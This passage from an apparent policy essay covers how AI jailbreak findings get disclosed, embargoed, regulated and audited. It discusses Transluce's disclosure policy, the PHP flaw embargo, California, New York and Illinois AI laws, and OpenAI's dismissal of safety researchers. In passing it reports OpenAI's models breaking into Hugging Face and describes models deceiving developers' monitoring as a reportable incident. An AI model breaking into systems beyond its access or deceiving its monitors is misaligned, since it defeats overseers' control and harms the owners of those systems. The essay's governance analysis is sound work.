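If nobody can fix the jailbreak, publishing it exposes people from the first day until nobody uses the model. Keeping it secret only delays this exposure, by an average of 1/*r*, which is 100 days when *r* is 0.01 per day and 50 days when it is 0.02.

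Secrecy is therefore always better in this version of the calculation, but its value depends on what people do with the extra time. The developer could use it to finish a safer successor, but organisations running the current model can add filters only if somebody warns them. The finder should publish a warning that explains how to reduce the risk but not how the jailbreak works.

#### What the calculation leaves out

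The calculation treats every day of exposure as equally harmful. After a rediscovery, perhaps one criminal group has the jailbreak, but after publication anyone can get it. If publication led to ten times as much misuse per day, five days after publication would be as harmful as 50 days after a rediscovery, and a 30-day private fix would be better at both rates.

Some omitted factors favour publication. Users who know about a flaw can protect themselves, and other companies can check their own models. The private repair time also isn't fixed, since a company that knows nobody will ever publish may take 300 days instead of 30.

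The rediscovery rate can change too. It rises when a new AI tool makes searching easier, and each person who learns of the finding may leak it. The calculation also assumes that the fix works. If the fix only blocks the exact prompt in the report, attackers may keep using a variant after everyone thinks the exposure has ended.

### Transluce's 60 days

AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, requires evaluators to have a disclosure policy. Transluce, one of the evaluators now assessing OpenAI's models, published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* on 27 August 2026. The policy divides flaws into two classes.

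To count as a security vulnerability, a finding must be reproducible and meet three conditions. People must widely agree that the behaviour is undesirable, it must help malicious people enough for them to cause concrete harm in the near future, and a specific, feasible fix must exist. Traditional security holes generally qualify, but only a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards do, mainly universal jailbreaks and weaknesses related to cyberattacks or biological weapons.

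Transluce will generally report these vulnerabilities to the developer before publishing them. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally wait no longer than 60 days to publish, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose models might have the same flaw.

Most other problems count as behavioural flaws, including flattery, deception, hate speech and harmful responses to people in mental health crises. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to apply it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

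Suppose Transluce finds that a chatbot encourages users' delusions. Waiting sixty days to publish would mainly protect the developer's sales, because attackers would gain little from the finding, a quick fix is unlikely, and families could use the information to choose a safer product.

This distinction is sensible, but the policy's definition of a security vulnerability requires a feasible fix. A universal jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix therefore doesn't qualify, even though the policy gives universal jailbreaks as an example. Read strictly, the policy guarantees advance notice of dangerous flaws only if they can be fixed.

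Transluce's policy partly solves this with an exception for dangerous information. Transluce may withhold anything that would foreseeably do more harm than good if published, such as details that would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The policy specifically mentions open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. Transluce may also give the developer more detail than it gives the public.

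Researchers may withhold some attack prompts even from the developer, to test later whether a fix works beyond the reported examples.

Transluce may also publish without first warning companies that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers or that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor. This exception gives companies a reason to treat researchers better and prevents them from using the notice period to prepare a legal threat. But the company's users, who had no part in the retaliation, would bear much of the risk. The exception could also be very broad, because few developers clearly protect jailbreak research. Transluce could reduce the risk to users by publishing a warning about such a company's model without the method.

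A confidentiality agreement can also override the policy, though Transluce promises to follow the spirit of its rules as far as the agreement allows. Transluce may learn the most when a company gives it privileged access, but that is also when the 60-day limit is least certain.

### Rules for conference papers

Academic conferences can influence disclosure because researchers want their papers accepted. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, included disclosure rules for flaws in all kinds of deployed systems in its call for papers for 2025. It considered 45 to 90 days' notice before publication consistent with researchers' ethical obligations, and allowed longer delays only in exceptional situations. Researchers could submit a paper before telling the vendor, but had to explain what they had done or planned to do about the flaw.

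NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asked researchers in its 2024 checklist to describe their safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. That would arguably cover a collection of working jailbreaks, but the question didn't set a period for notifying companies.

USENIX Security put more weight on reproducibility. For its 2025 conference, it expected researchers to share their data and code by default and to explain any decision not to. Someone submitting a jailbreak paper would have to justify withholding prompts they considered too dangerous to release.

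These approaches suit different findings. A notice period works well when a company can block the jailbreak before the paper appears. It does little for an open-weight model, because the prompt may be just as dangerous after 90 days. In that case, it is more useful to ask what the researchers will release and to whom, as NeurIPS did. Reviewers could also check the full prompts privately, so the published paper can leave some out without readers having to rely entirely on the researchers' word.

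### An embargo when attackers have AI

The embargo on the PHP flaws lasted at least seven weeks, from Calif's report in August to the release on 21 October 2026. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, explains that the companies involved wanted to keep the flaws quiet until patches were ready because AI models can now produce exploits quickly. A leak might now give attackers a working attack the same day, rather than the few days' advantage it once gave them.

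An embargo binds only the people who know about it. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that one of the people who spread the news early did not know about any restrictions. Stricter contracts with distributors would not have prevented that.

Some attackers may not have needed a leak. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did. But Amazon recorded one of the attempted attacks that came before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

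Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, suggests that highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Outsiders can't tell which, but both are reasons to keep embargoes short. AI also raises the rate of rediscovery in the calculation above, because if defenders can use it to find a flaw that had been in the code for over a decade, attackers with similar tools may find the flaw too.

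Publishing everything in August would almost certainly have been worse, because no patch existed. Whittaker thinks the embargo probably protected many servers, but adds that everyone was lucky the flaws were hard to exploit.

The extent of the damage is still disputed. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, used a headline describing an exploit that "ravages servers". A month later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

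News of a flaw can help both defenders and attackers, even without technical details. InfoQ describes operators spending release day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed. A few days' notice with no technical details would have let them do some of this in advance. But attackers would also have learned where to look, and anyone can ask an AI model to search PHP's public source code. The PHP team took this kind of risk seriously enough to bring the release forward when only the catalogue numbers had leaked.

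A similar announcement about a hosted AI model reveals less to attackers. They can't download the model to search for the flaw, and they already assume that it has jailbreaks. They might try harder after hearing that someone had succeeded, but they would still have to work out the method themselves.

### What to publish and what to withhold

For a serious jailbreak of a hosted model, these arguments suggest different treatment for different parts of the finding.

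| Part of the finding | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| That the jailbreak exists, and which model versions it affects | Publish after a fix or an agreed deadline, or earlier if users can protect themselves |
| Its severity and success rate | Publish at the same time |
| The time between the report and the fix | Publish once the fix is in place, or publish the time elapsed so far if the deadline passes first |
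| A general description of the technique | Publish once the other affected companies have had time to respond |
| Working prompts | Withhold from the public, but share with affected companies and, where useful, vetted researchers |
| Harmful answers | Withhold, and share only what specialists need to judge the danger |

This is close to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want bounty agreements to allow. If finders could publish repair times, customers could compare companies, and companies would find it harder to hide slow repairs.

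The model version and the date matter because results go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on FAR.AI's leaderboard in July 2026, but by 3 August Barton-Cooper and Gleave were citing a universal jailbreak that had made it help with cyberattacks. Readers who saw only the first result could easily have thought the model safer than it was.

Publishing a jailbreak technique can also raise its severity score on Anthropic's scale, so the finder should say whether the score describes the jailbreak before or after publication.

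The general description is the hardest part to get right, because it has to teach other researchers something without being so specific that a reader can ask an AI model to turn it into a working prompt. The finder can test a draft by asking a trusted colleague who hasn't seen the jailbreak to reconstruct it from the description. If the colleague succeeds in an afternoon, the draft contains too much detail.

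Researchers can preserve some reproducibility by demonstrating the technique on a harmless request that the model normally refuses. But they should first check that readers couldn't simply swap in a dangerous one. If readers could, the demonstration is a working jailbreak and should be handled the same way as the prompts.

Some prompts can become public later, for instance once the company has retired the model and the technique no longer works on its successors or on competitors' models. Others, such as a prompt that only makes a chatbot swear, need no embargo, and the finder can publish them in full.

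## Who holds the companies and the researchers to account?

A finder has little power over a company that mishandles a jailbreak report, apart from threatening to publish. The main US laws on advanced AI don't require the company to answer the report, grade it fairly or fix the flaw. The company can also close the finder's account the same day. The table lists who can act in the United States when a company fails in its duties.

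| Company's failure | Who can act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a report | The finder, by publishing | An NDA, or the risk of helping attackers |
| Grading a jailbreak too low | Usually nobody outside the company | Outsiders rarely see the evidence or the scoring |
| Punishing an employee who raises concerns | The employee, in court | The law covers only some staff and some disclosures |
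| Punishing an outside researcher | The researcher, if the company promised safe harbor | Few promises cover accounts |
| Misleading the public about catastrophic risk | A state attorney general | Somebody has to notice |

### Do companies ignore reports because they fear lawsuits?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies stay silent because a plaintiff could later use their answer in court. Someone suing for negligence generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. If an engineer has written in an internal log that a jailbreak is dangerous, the log helps prove that the company foresaw the harm. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that this might deter developers from documenting their models' risks.

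The two authors cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI backed away after a public backlash, while Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start. The testimony is good evidence that OpenAI worries about liability, but much weaker evidence that any company has ignored a report for that reason. OpenAI was also paying for reports of biological jailbreaks that year.

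Ignoring a report would also be a poor legal defence. Suppose someone had hurt people using the jailbreak that Barton-Cooper sent to xAI in October 2025. The victims' lawyers could ask a court to make the company hand over its emails. They would find his screenshots and the automated reply, which would prove that the screenshots had arrived. A company that had logged the report, tested the jailbreak and blocked it could use the log to show that it had taken care. Federal rules of evidence also stop plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence.

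The argument is stronger for flaws that nobody outside the company has reported, since a company that doesn't look for a problem creates no record of it. A cautious lawyer might also prefer a lower severity score, because a written rating of "critical" followed by a two-month delay would look terrible in court.

Developers in the US face broadly similar liability law, yet Anthropic opened a public programme for cyber jailbreaks while xAI sent an automated reply. Fear of lawsuits may contribute to companies' silence, but it can't explain this difference by itself.

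New York has tried to make it less risky for a developer to report an incident. Under its new AI law, a developer that reports one can still argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe this as an attempt to "dampen the sting of liability". The law also exempts the reports from public records requests, but it does not bar their use as evidence in a lawsuit.

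### Would a jailbreak report trigger incident reporting?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define this as any of four events:

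- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and not during a test designed to elicit such behaviour

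If the biologist with the universal jailbreak for dangerous virus questions reports it to a chatbot's maker, the company doesn't have to tell either state, however dangerous the jailbreak is. This is because nobody has tampered with the weights, lost control of the model or suffered any harm, and the model hasn't deceived its developer.

California's legislators chose this narrow scope. According to a California Assembly analysis, they amended the bill to limit some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This keeps the state from receiving large numbers of reports about minor jailbreaks, but officials may not learn of a serious one until after an attack.

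A company would still have to report an attack that used a jailbreak to kill more than 50 people. If a jailbroken AI agent lied to its developer's monitoring system, the company might have to report that too, even if nobody was hurt. If a researcher provoked the lie on purpose, the exception for tests would probably apply, since neither law specifies who must run the tests.

The reporting deadlines apply only to events that qualify as incidents. California gives developers 15 days after they discover an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours after they decide that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

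The biologist can write to the state directly, because both laws create a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. But people filling in the form are asked to explain why the event qualifies, and officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. SB 53 also requires developers, when they release a new model, to publish a way for people to contact them, but it doesn't require them to reply.

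Two other duties in these laws may help the biologist more. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that had received the biologist's report but announced that it knew of no universal jailbreak for biology might break the law, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. A dated report could therefore be useful evidence for a state attorney general.

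Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, which reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the California law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Enforcement could also draw on researchers who find flaws in the models, but many of those who know most have signed non-disclosure agreements.

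### What an auditor could check

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may insist on supervised reading at its offices and forbid note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

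If a company's framework promises to assess every report of a biological jailbreak within two days, the auditor can take a sample of reports and list those assessed late. Without such a promise, the auditor has no deadline to check against. A company can therefore pass the audit more easily by promising less, much as it can reduce the number of reportable flaws by claiming less in its model card.

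The audit's scope is also somewhat unclear. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, but the Act's text refers only to the section on frameworks and transparency reports. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. An auditor would probably look at incident handling anyway, because the framework has to describe it.

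New York's bill originally required outside auditors too, but legislators removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December under the White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before they know what the audits must cover. The standards could require companies to log the date, grade and outcome of each outside report. Without such a log, an auditor could confirm that a company has a safety team but not whether the team responds to reports.

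### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators and auditors depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked the evaluator METR to investigate independently. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices over six days. They reported that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

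Members of Congress were less satisfied. In September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that new reporting suggested the company might have limited the investigation. This is compatible with METR's statement, since a company can restrict what investigators look at without censoring what they write. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs Casar had asked for. OpenAI's reply to him had relied partly on the work of METR and Redwood, so any limits on those investigators also affected what Congress learned.

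On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a program manager. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI later described a pattern of misconduct that included several violations, but did not say what they were or connect them with METR.

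In a letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns to the news site *The Information* about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, or doing anything wrong in their contacts with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting other outside auditors.

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired each gave a separate explanation. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above the company's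 near-term interests. The letter said that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said it had acted after "a thorough investigation", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can believe telling an evaluator something is part of the job while a manager believes it breaks a confidentiality rule. OpenAI may have privacy or legal reasons for withholding the details, but without them other staff can't tell which conversations are safe. In November OpenAI named METR among its first embedded assessors, so the three researchers' worst fear about METR has not come true. But the appointment doesn't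 show whether OpenAI's remaining employees now speak to METR as freely as before.

A company could prevent much of this uncertainty by giving staff written rules on what they may tell an evaluator and naming someone they can ask when in doubt. The evaluator should have a copy of the rules too.

### Who whistleblower law protects

In June 2024, a group of OpenAI insiders called for stronger protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). SB 53 now requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it and quarterly updates to the company's directors.

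California's law protects a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or that the company has broken the law on advanced AI. The employee can report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

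METR is none of these, so sharing information with it wouldn't in itself qualify for protection, even if that was the employee's job. But if the employee had also warned a manager about a catastrophic danger, that warning might qualify. Once the employee proved that the warning had contributed to their dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees who don't fit the definition can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report lawbreaking.

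Illinois gives similar staff a similar right, but its Act creates no private right to sue, so staff would have to rely on the state's older whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

None of this applies to outside researchers. SB 53 forbids developers from making covered employees sign contracts that prevent these disclosures, but it doesn't mention the NDAs that bounty participants sign. A federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects anyone from trade secret claims if they confidentially tell a government official about a suspected violation of law. That may not help the biologist, because leaving a jailbreak unfixed is usually legal. Legislators could solve this by extending the protection to anyone who reports a serious flaw to a named government body, whether or not they work for the company.

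### What researchers have to answer for

A company can enforce a researcher's duties much more easily than a researcher can enforce the company's. Identity checks connect an account to a person, logs record what that person asked, and the company can suspend the account without anyone else's agreement. These powers are reasonable when the researcher is using a model with fewer safeguards, but the same company often writes the rules, investigates the breach and hears the appeal.

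Researchers should keep their own records of what they tested, when, and whom they told. A researcher accused of misuse could use these records to show that the testing stopped after a few successes. If a working prompt appears online, a list of everyone who received it would help trace the leak. The records may contain the model's dangerous answers, so they need as much protection as the original finding.

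Identity checks can also discourage honest reports. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would verify everyone who submits a jailbreak, which would help it pay the right person and keep out criminals looking for information. But an employee or a bounty participant might report a problem only if they could stay anonymous. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports and check identity only when someone wanted payment or access to other people's findings.

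Conflicts of interest are another problem. METR is funded by donations, but it receives free access to models from companies it assesses. Its website promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. Its early work was less independent than many people assumed. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that its tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots under NDA and that nobody should call them audits. METR now publishes its findings and has adopted AEF-1, the evaluators' standard on independence.

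Independent finders have no equivalent standard. Someone who publishes a jailbreak may work for a competitor, sell a product that claims to prevent it, or hope the model's developer will hire them. Amazon, whose researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak, develops models of its own. Readers should know about such interests when the finder also says how serious the flaw is, although the interests don't make the finding false and others can repeat the test.

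A finder who breaks an NDA can be sued for breach of contract. Liability is less clear for someone who signed nothing and published a jailbreak that an attacker then used. A victim would have to show that the publication led to the attack, which would be difficult if the attacker could have found the method elsewhere. disclose.io points out in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* that none of the measures it reviewed makes researchers liable. But New York's shared-responsibility provision leaves a developer free to blame a finder for the harm.

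Lawsuits are a clumsy response to leaks like those of the PHP flaws, because a coordinator would have to prove in court how much damage the leak caused. The coordinator could instead give Calif or Chainguard less notice next time, or require safer handling. Even a careless leak of a working biological jailbreak might justify permanent exclusion from advance notice.

### Appeals, published figures and ratings

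For disputes about severity, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeal to an independent expert, who would apply the company's published criteria. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to count the decision in its public statistics. The expert would need enough access to the model to test the jailbreak. To keep costs down, the company could limit appeals to findings that might be severe.

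This seems the most useful remedy for unfair grading, because it leaves urgent decisions with the company but makes repeated underrating visible. It doesn't help a finder whose report the company never grades, so an appeals process should treat a missed deadline as a rejection, which the finder can then appeal.

Besides repair times, the two authors want published figures on how often people find jailbreaks and how severe they are. Simple totals could mislead, because a company with an easy reporting form and good rewards will receive more reports than one that ignores them, and so may look less safe.

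Repair times can mislead too. A company might receive ten valid reports, fix eight in five days each and still have the two hardest open after 200 days. Its average is five days if it counts only finished repairs, but 44 days and rising if it includes the time the open cases have taken so far. Useful figures would include the number of reports received, accepted, rejected and still open, and the results of appeals.

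From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly figures on critical safety incidents, but these will be anonymous totals that leave out most jailbreaks, so they won't show how each company handles them. New York could do more without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets its regulator consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. These could include publishing how long companies take to fix serious jailbreaks.

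Outside groups can rate a company without its permission. Since 2024, the Future of Life Institute has asked a panel of outside experts in AI and governance to grade developers for its Safety Index. In earlier editions, its staff collected evidence from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies, and the experts then gave letter grades in several subjects.

In the Summer 2026 edition, the panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment as a whole. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the grade stands for "uneven validity or elicitation" and "little external input". These mostly concern how well the companies test their models, so the grade doesn't show whether anyone answers a jailbreak report. The institute both designs the index and campaigns on AI risks, although using outside graders reduces its influence on the results.

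Ratings of this kind reward companies for good written policies, because documents are the easiest evidence to compare. A rating organisation could learn more by having several researchers report similar jailbreaks to each company's public reporting channel, without mentioning the rating. It could then publish how long each company took to reply, whether a person read the report, and whether the jailbreak still worked a month later.
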